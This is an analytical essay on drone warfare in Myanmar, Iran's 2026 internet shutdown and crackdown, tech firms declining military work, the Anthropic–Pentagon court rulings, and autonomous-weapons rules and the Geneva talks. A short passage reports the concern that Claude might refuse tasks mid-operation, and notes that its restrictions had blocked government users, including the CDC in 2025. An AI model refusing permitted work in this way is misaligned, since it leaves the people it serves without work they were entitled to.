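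Myanmar's resistance raised much of its money online. The National Unity Government sold bonds and lottery tickets, and supporters at home and abroad sent donations. The army pursued donors through banks and payment apps, so donating from an account in one's own name was risky.

Commercial drones gave these groups a way to attack from the air. A former long-distance bus driver led one of the drone units. The groups first used drones in December 2021, and ACLED, a conflict monitor, has since recorded more than 2,100 of their drone strikes, according to NDTV. The real number is higher because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in a day as a single event and leaves out strikes that happen during a battle, as its *The war from the sky* (2025) explains.

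In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies, along with several People's Defence Forces, began an offensive called Operation 1027. They took large parts of northern Myanmar, and the following year captured the city of Lashio. Cheap drones contributed to their success, but the ethnic armies also had experienced fighters and secure bases, so the offensive was not the work of a loose network alone.

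The army then recovered, for several reasons:

- It began enforcing a conscription law to refill its ranks.
- China supported it and put pressure on the ethnic armies near its border. Mathieson (2026), in *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War*, writes that the rebels gave up Lashio after China intervened.
- It bought drones of its own. By the end of 2025 it seemed to have 19 models, from China, Russia and Iran, according to The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025).
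- Its jammers disrupted the rebels' drones, which were also short of parts, as DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported.

Ordinary airstrikes remained the most common tactic of Myanmar's army in 2025, but it increasingly used drones to find targets for them. It also adopted a much simpler aircraft, the paramotor, which is a paraglider with an engine. A soldier flies it over a village and drops bombs. ACLED recorded 2 incidents involving paramotors in 2024 and 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction on Myanmar's villages* (2026). Air power suits an army short of reliable infantry because a few crews can attack places that the army can't hold on the ground.

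The rebels are still fighting in the air, though. On 10 September 2026, six of their drones attacked the air base at Tada-U, near Mandalay, according to AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea*. State media claimed the defenders had intercepted all six without damage, but the civilian airport that shares the runway was still closed two days later. The same month, the Arakan Army, an ethnic army in the west, used electronic warfare to bring down junta drones supplying a besieged base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

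Estimates of territorial control in Myanmar are rough. YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) reports that share of the country's territory for September 2026. The article is a weak source, the figure depends heavily on what counts as holding a place, and a third of the land may contain far less than a third of the people. Mathieson's account from early 2026 is more useful because it covers each front separately. The army had retaken several towns in northern Shan State and ground in Kayah State, while the Arakan Army had kept its gains and come within a few kilometres of the centre of Sittwe, the capital of Rakhine State.

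Mathieson reports an estimated 90,000 deaths on both sides in the five years since the coup, and more than 3.5 million displaced people. By mid-2026 the army's arson campaign had contributed to the destruction of over 125,000 homes, according to a local research group cited in ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026).

Myanmar's rebels have done without the foreign loans and central supply that support Ukraine's drone crews. Their record suggests that dispersed groups with cheap drones can surprise an army and hold out against it for years. But the drones gave them a clear advantage for only about three years, since an army with an air force and foreign suppliers could buy the same technology in larger numbers. (China has also made foreign aid and a refuge across the border, which mattered so much in earlier guerrilla wars, unreliable here.)

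### Cameras and headscarves in Iran

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Iranian, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests followed for months. The police later came to rely less on street patrols and more on cameras for much of their work enforcing the dress rules. From April 2023 they identified women without headscarves on camera, sent text messages to the owners of the cars the women were travelling in, and impounded some of the cars. An app called Nazer also let approved members of the public report a car's number plate.

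Dragging a woman into a van might start a protest, but sending her a text message probably would not. The system also required fewer officers to do work that some of them may have disliked. Despite the cameras, many women in Tehran were going out with their heads uncovered by 2025, and the government had held back a harsher law that parliament had already passed. The government could easily identify offenders, but punishing so many of them might have set off another uprising.

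### The shutdown of January 2026

New protests began on 28 December 2025 and spread across Iran. On the evening of 8 January the authorities cut the internet nationwide. Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, later identified more than 4,200 people who died in the crackdown. Of those whose date of death it could establish, 91% (3,356 people) died on 8 or 9 January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*.

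Estimates of the total differ a lot.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 |
| Iran Human Rights | 22 January | At least 3,428, possibly over 20,000 |
| HRANA | 22 January | At least 4,902 |
| HRANA | 27 January | At least 6,126 |
| Iran Human Rights, named victims only | September | Over 4,200 |

HRANA, a US-based group, confirms each death through activists in Iran. The table's first count comes from Okezone's *Iran Rilis Jumlah Resmi Korban Jiwa Protes Massal, 3.117 Orang Dinyatakan Tewas* (2026), and its second from TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026). Liberal.gr's *Ιράν* (2026) is the source for Iran Human Rights' January figures.

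The government's total is almost certainly too low. The list published by the president's office omitted 27 people whom Iran Human Rights found on provincial lists and another 20 whom state media had named. The group's figure of 4,200 is a minimum, because the shutdown, pressure on families and limited access to hospitals made it harder to identify victims. A total of 6,000 or more is quite plausible. The figure of 20,000 is much more doubtful, since it dates from a time when hardly anyone could check, and months of work have produced names for about a fifth of that number.

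Witnesses told Iran Human Rights that many people who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before. The shutdown may therefore have kept some people on the streets who would have stayed at home if they had seen the videos, and it may have kept others at home who would have come out in anger.

The internet shutdown may have affected the security forces as well. In the threshold model, most soldiers refuse only once they know enough others have. With the internet down, a policeman in Shiraz would have found it much harder to hear about a refusal in Tabriz, though he could still see what the men next to him were doing.

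There is no well-documented case of a whole unit refusing orders or changing sides that January. Individuals may have refused without anyone outside hearing of it. But security forces killed people in at least 30 of Iran's 31 provinces, mostly within two days, and they could hardly have done so if refusal had been common. Radio Farda's *کمیته حقیقت‌یاب سازمان ملل* says the UN's fact-finding mission reported killings in all 31. Iran relies on the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia, for this work. Both select members partly for loyalty, as Saddam Hussein did for his special guard.

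In January 2026, a few engineers could cut off the country's communications, but the shooting, which included snipers and direct fire into crowds, still took large numbers of armed men who obeyed orders. The crackdown is therefore poor evidence that technology has freed rulers from needing soldiers.

Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled Starlink terminals, which exchange signals directly with satellites and so bypass Iran's gateways. But interference made the service unreliable in parts of the country during the shutdown, and owners risked prison under a 2025 law. There were also too few terminals to replace a national network. Even 50,000 would be only one for every 1,800 people in a country of about 90 million. The terminals were more useful for sending videos out of the country than for helping a crowd decide where to go.

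After the shootings, the government executed at least 29 men between March and August 2026 following rushed trials connected to the protests, according to the UN's investigators, and more than 70 other people were still at risk of execution.

### Movements without a single leader

Myanmar's army arrested Aung San Suu Kyi on the first day of the coup, which might have ended the resistance if it had depended on her orders. But people in hundreds of places started their own groups, and the army has never been able to end the war by capturing one person or one headquarters. Each group also knows little about the others, so an informer or a seized phone exposes fewer people.

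Iran's protesters had no single leader to arrest either, but this did not protect them. The government was willing to fire into crowds in thirty provinces, which did not require knowing who their leaders were.

Groups without a common command find it hard to fight together, particularly when the enemy offers them separate deals. For example, an army with 100 battalions might face five rebel groups and deploy 20 battalions against each. If three of the groups sign ceasefires, and the army leaves five battalions to watch each of them, it can send about 42 against each of the other two. Each ceasefire may benefit the group that signs it, but together the ceasefires make it much easier for the army to defeat the remaining groups, and perhaps to attack the signatories later.

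Something like this seems to be happening in Myanmar. DVB (2026), a Burmese broadcaster, reported ACLED's forecast that ceasefires in the border states would free regular battalions for central Myanmar, where many of the People's Defence Forces fight. Resistance groups there have also fought each other over oil wells, gold mines and copper mines. RSIS describes the resistance as tactically coordinated but divided by politics and ethnicity.

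A shutdown probably harms a loose network more than it harms an army. Soldiers have military radios, and if they lose contact they can follow their last orders. Groups that agree on each operation by phone have to act alone or find a slower way to agree.

Loose networks are also hard to hold responsible. On 20 February 2026 a drone hit a passenger plane that was about to take off from Myitkyina, in the north, and damaged its nose, fuselage and tail. Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* blames the resistance, but no group admitted to the attack. In an army with a single command, somebody would have had the authority to investigate and to forbid further attacks. The lack of a single command also makes bargaining difficult, because a government has little reason to offer concessions to a negotiator who can't make the fighters stop. Iran's government had nobody to negotiate with in January, although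 it showed little sign of wanting to negotiate.

Governing takes still more organisation, because a group has to run courts, schools and prisons and collect taxes. The Arakan Army has probably gone furthest with this in recent years. Mathieson says it has expanded its administration and public services in Rakhine. It has a single commander and a clear hierarchy, so Myanmar's military would gain far more by killing him than by killing the leader of any one People's Defence Force.

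## Companies and engineers who refuse military work

American technology companies have more freedom to refuse governments than the mobile operators of Myanmar and Iran, which could hardly say no when their governments told them to cut the network. Armies increasingly depend on these American companies for software, data storage and AI models. Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each publicly turned down some military or surveillance work.

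### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles in the footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and around a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Days later it published principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms.

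The signatories made up less than 5% of the staff at Google's parent company, but many had scarce skills and could easily have found other jobs. The contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at first. Google therefore had more to lose by upsetting its engineers than by disappointing one customer, although some executives had hoped Maven would lead to much larger deals.

After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the leading role, and the project grew into Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the United States used in Iran in 2026. There seems to be no good public evidence of how long Google's departure delayed the project. In February 2025 Google's managers reversed the decision the engineers had won from them and dropped the company's pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should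 help them protect national security.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Some sources said officers had used the calls to research bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts, and that month some of them occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several protesters.

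On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records, not the calls, because it does not look at customers' content. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to store it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army confirmed this, so nobody has publicly established where the data went.

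Microsoft could have switched off the service at any time, but it says it did not know what the unit was storing until journalists reported it. The unit moved its data during the seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, so the leakers and reporters probably did more to disrupt the unit than Microsoft's refusal did.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented, because it went to court. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's language model, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon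 still gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

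On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

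Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later described the formal designation more narrowly. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

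The formal designations followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

### Two rulings that mostly fit together

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

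| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
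| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to object beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Lin could not see how a company that openly stated its terms, and offered to leave if the customer disliked them, was an adversary planning sabotage. The appeals court did not have to find that Anthropic was an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that it did so with "noble intentions",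 as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but thought the motive made no difference.

Henderson thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

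A broad reading of "manipulate" could affect many other companies, since most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. But the law also requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

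The two courts considered much the same dispute but disagreed about free speech and why the government had acted. The different laws can't explain their disagreement about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in San Francisco and Washington. They disagreed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, which are easier to see as punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon itself buys. But Lin thought the formal designation was retaliation too. She pointed out that the memo behind it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

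For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

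### Could Claude stop working in a war?

The appeals court majority's most practical concern was that AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If Anthropic could cause such a shutdown from its offices, the Pentagon would have good reason to worry.

According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot change Claude, turn it off or see what anyone asks it once the Pentagon has installed a copy. To alter its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using. The government had originally warned of "backdoors", but it offered no evidence and stopped pressing the point. The ban on autonomous weapons was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see whether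 the Pentagon was keeping it.

The government's worry is more convincing when it doesn't depend on Anthropic interfering. The company trains Claude to follow a set of principles, so Claude might refuse a task on its own in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit noted that the restrictions on Claude had stopped government users more than once. In one known case, which is less alarming, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

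Testing can find some unwanted refusals in advance, but probably not all. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason to be cautious about every language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than its competitors. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

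The Pentagon had two other incidents in mind. In December 2025, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic suggested that officers could phone the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would not have time to phone. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Even so, an officer planning the next operation would understandably have been uneasy.

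### Private limits and elected government

Anthropic's best argument is that nobody else had set the limits. If Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to analyse data about Americans, "all lawful uses" may permit things that most legislators never considered. A supplier also knows how its model fails. If it thinks the model will sometimes mistake civilians for fighters, it has a good reason not to sell the model for identifying targets, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for an aircraft it was not built for.

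The first argument for the government's side is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The limits a company sets may also be bad ones. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend a country under attack because its owner sympathises with the attacker or wants to protect sales in the attacker's country. Musk's decision about Starlink near Crimea shows how much can depend on one owner. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority thought the President and the Secretary of War had to weigh such risks.

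Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. But Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may buy its AI from anyone it likes. So they agree that Anthropic could refuse and that the Pentagon could stop buying from it, but they disagree about what else the government may do in response.

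I think the government's argument is stronger against a company that approves individual operations than against one that states its limits in advance. A commander who knows that a tool can't be used for autonomous weapons can get a different tool. If he has to wait during a battle for a company in San Francisco to approve an operation, he may learn of a refusal too late to find an alternative.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) backed Anthropic in court but does not want people to depend on companies like it. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, objects to a system in which a few powerful people decide in closed contract talks how much surveillance Americans face. He wants Congress to pass privacy safeguards. He also notes that Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers use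 its technology are protected speech. A company that set the same limits without criticising the government might therefore have a weaker case.

A law would have other advantages over a contract. It would bind every supplier and still apply after a change of management, whereas Google's pledge lasted less than seven years.

### What rivals agreed to

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He told Anthropic that plenty of other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

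OpenAI announced its own deal on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This gives limited protection, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

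According to press reports, xAI and Google also agreed to allow all lawful uses of their AI. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The full contracts are not public, so it is hard to tell how much these clauses would prevent.

The government-technology news site MeriTalk quotes Michael as saying that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. He said that systems including OpenAI's and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks with little disruption. He had obvious reasons to say so, but if he is roughly right, the Pentagon took about four months to mostly replace a supplier it had praised for two years.

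### When a supplier's refusal binds

A refusal has more effect when few others can do the job. Suppose each capable company has an 80% chance of refusing a contract and they all decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 64% with two companies but only 33% with five, and the government needs just one to accept. In practice, companies respond to each other's decisions. A rival's refusal might encourage a company to refuse as well, but the company might also take the contract for the money, or for fear of being treated as Anthropic was.

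Anthropic had more leverage when it had something others lacked. In April it announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. This was weeks after the President had promised that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

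A company also has more leverage when the military continues to depend on it. Microsoft ran the computers that held Unit 8200's recordings, so it could cut off the service at once. Anthropic had given the Pentagon finished copies of Claude, which would have kept working if the company had withdrawn. It could only withhold future models, which would hurt the Pentagon slowly as the old ones became outdated.

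The more easily a supplier can switch off a service, the more reason an army has to avoid depending on that supplier by keeping a second one, insisting on running the software itself, or building its own. Unit 8200 moved its data as soon as its dependence on Microsoft became a problem. A threat to withdraw service may therefore work best the first time, against a customer that did not expect it.

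How much a company loses by refusing military work depends largely on the law. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. A company might give up a contract on principle but be unable to survive a boycott by all of its customers who also sell to the government. If Lin's ruling stands, the government will find it harder to threaten such a boycott. It can still exclude a company from all Pentagon work for training its model to refuse some requests if the appeals ruling stands and the Secretary finds the exclusion necessary for national security.

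Individual engineers risk less than soldiers do. Xu Qinxian went to prison for five years, while the Google employees who resigned over Maven lost jobs that many of them could replace. Engineers can also organise inside a company before it signs a contract. But their influence depends on their employer needing them, and it usually ends when the work moves to another firm. Thirty-eight people working in AI supported Anthropic in the California case, including some at OpenAI and Google, which were among the companies replacing it.

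## Rules that require human control of weapons

OpenAI's contract limits autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and that policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The limit Anthropic wanted did not depend on those requirements.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even different functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, then let it select its own targets.

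Three senior officials (two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check that testing has been realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator what to do.

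Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption, although it contributed to at least one of the friendly-fire deaths in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

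The 2023 version was apparently still in force in late November 2026, with no public replacement. The Pentagon could change it without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

The American military's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could matter as much as any change to the directive's wording. The directive would apply to the command, like the rest of the department, but a command created to use such weapons would have a strong interest in getting them approved quickly. All three reviewers work in the same building as the people requesting approval.

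### Control or command

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In later work, the group and the political scientist Heather Roff called for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and someone accountable for the result. Many governments have adopted the phrase, but the United States prefers "judgment", partly because "control" suggests that a person must steer the weapon.

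The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test with two conditions in 2018. First, a system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it. If they would hold fire when a school bus stops beside a targeted tank, the system should too. Second, at least one person who designed or used the system must have understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack.

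Other scholars speak of command instead of control, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues do in the title of *Meaningful Human Command*. A general sets an objective and limits, and is responsible for what follows, without controlling each soldier's rifle. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher, compares this to a document in which a patient states in advance what treatment to give if she loses consciousness. A commander would similarly write down beforehand what a weapon may do once events move too fast, or last too long, for a person to follow.

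Suppose a commander releases a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it finds a target, over an area of 100 square kilometres for six hours. It is looking for missile launchers, but 50 civilian lorries drive through the area every hour. If it mistakes one lorry in 200 for a launcher, and no real launcher turns up first, there is a 78% chance that it will attack a lorry. If the commander releases it for only one hour, the chance falls to 22%. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

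Directive 3000.09 could allow this weapon after a full senior review, because the commander exercised judgement at launch. Article 36's standard would at least require a working radio link and someone with time to use it. The philosophers' test depends on whether the weapon can detect what its commander would have cared about, and a drone that recognises only launchers can't detect a school bus. The requirement for human command would be met if the order had set tight limits, such as one hour, one road and no attack near buildings.

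But the comparison with a general leaves out the soldier's own judgment. A soldier sent to the same road can see that it is full of refugees and hold fire, even if his orders never mentioned refugees. The weapon has only the limits that somebody thought to write. Its commander is still responsible, but no longer has a subordinate who might disobey him.

### What the Geneva conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to consider rules for autonomous weapons. They worked by consensus, so any party could block a decision. The talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November.

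The final document instructs a group of government experts to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the adopted text. The group must report in 2028 and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The previous mandate, as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, called only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts' task has therefore moved from listing elements to drafting a text, but states have not committed to making that text legally binding.

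| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by seven states | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts will have 20 days of meetings in all, fewer than under any of the three proposals.

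Some press accounts overstated or understated the decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported that countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, but the decision doesn't contain the word "negotiate". Khaama Press wrote that they had agreed to "continue discussions", which leaves out the new instruction to draft. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) came out before the final night's deal.

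Reports also differ on how many states wanted a treaty. Anews reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour at the conference. The figure of 163 comes from a vote on 29 October in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which is open to all UN members, not only the convention's parties. That resolution called for negotiating an instrument, so the 163 states may not all support binding rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* describes it as a General Assembly vote, but a committee's resolution still has to go to the full Assembly.

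Russia, the United States and Israel were among the five countries that voted against the resolution, along with Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. In Geneva the first three also opposed binding rules, for reasons that partly differed:

- Russia considered any restrictions or bans premature. It also objected to letting the European Union and campaign groups take part as observers, which stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on its first day. It never did adopt one, though the final document doesn't say who was responsible.
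- The United States argued that governments can update a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.
- Israel opposed binding commitments as well, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but its reasoning received much less coverage.

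The Insider, a Russian news site citing The Guardian, reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted only a political commitment.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It is open, but the experts must also agree on their recommendation by consensus, so the governments that opposed a treaty in 2026 can oppose one again in 2028. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had asked for a binding protocol within a year. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

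The conference endorsed the elements that the experts, including those from Russia and the United States, had agreed by consensus on 4 September. Under these elements, people must use such weapons within a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. People should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Such limits would help with the loitering weapon, since cutting its duration from six hours to one removed most of the risk to lorries. But the elements set no number of hours, and the experts could not agree to ban weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

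The elements also don't cover weapons for which a person chooses the specific target and the moment of attack. They usually wouldn't cover Ukrainian drones that steer themselves only for the last few hundred metres, but they would cover the Russian V2U, which picks its own target. Lavender and Maven aren't covered, because they propose targets and people make the decision.

### The military case against strict control

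Officers have good reasons to dislike a rule that a person must approve every attack. A crew under a salvo of ballistic missiles can't consider each one separately. Jamming is an even harder problem, because an enemy could protect his vehicles by cutting the radio link needed for human approval. A state that follows the rule may also lose soldiers to one that ignores it.

Speed is a good reason to automate missile defence, where the targets are objects and delay can kill the people below. It is a much weaker reason to automate attacks on people in their homes, which officers in Gaza had weeks to prepare. An army could let machines intercept rockets without also using them to search for people to attack.

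Terminal guidance of the kind Ukraine uses partly solves the problem of jamming, because a person still chooses what to hit. This doesn't work for a weapon that has to find its own target behind enemy lines. Its commander would have to send it only where there are few civilians, keep the search short, or accept that some drones will return or crash without attacking.

No rule fully solves the problem of an enemy who cheats. In 1995, a protocol to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them, and 111 states have joined it. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Autonomous drones are probably more like anti-personnel mines, which soldiers near a dangerous border want. Most of the world banned those mines in a separate 1997 treaty after the convention's parties had failed to, but Russia and the United States never joined, and in 2025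 five European countries near Russia decided to leave.

A government can still have its own reasons for restraint, such as preventing unreliable weapons from killing friendly pilots. The United States has kept Directive 3000.09 for over a decade without asking Russia to adopt anything similar.

### Would a treaty help an operator who wants to say no?

Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone might wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on software that its owner can change overnight. A missing radio, as on the V2U, is good evidence that a drone attacks without approval, but most drones have radios. Armies could keep sealed records of who approved each attack and when, and Ukraine already stores video of its hits, but few governments would show such records to a foreign inspector during a war.

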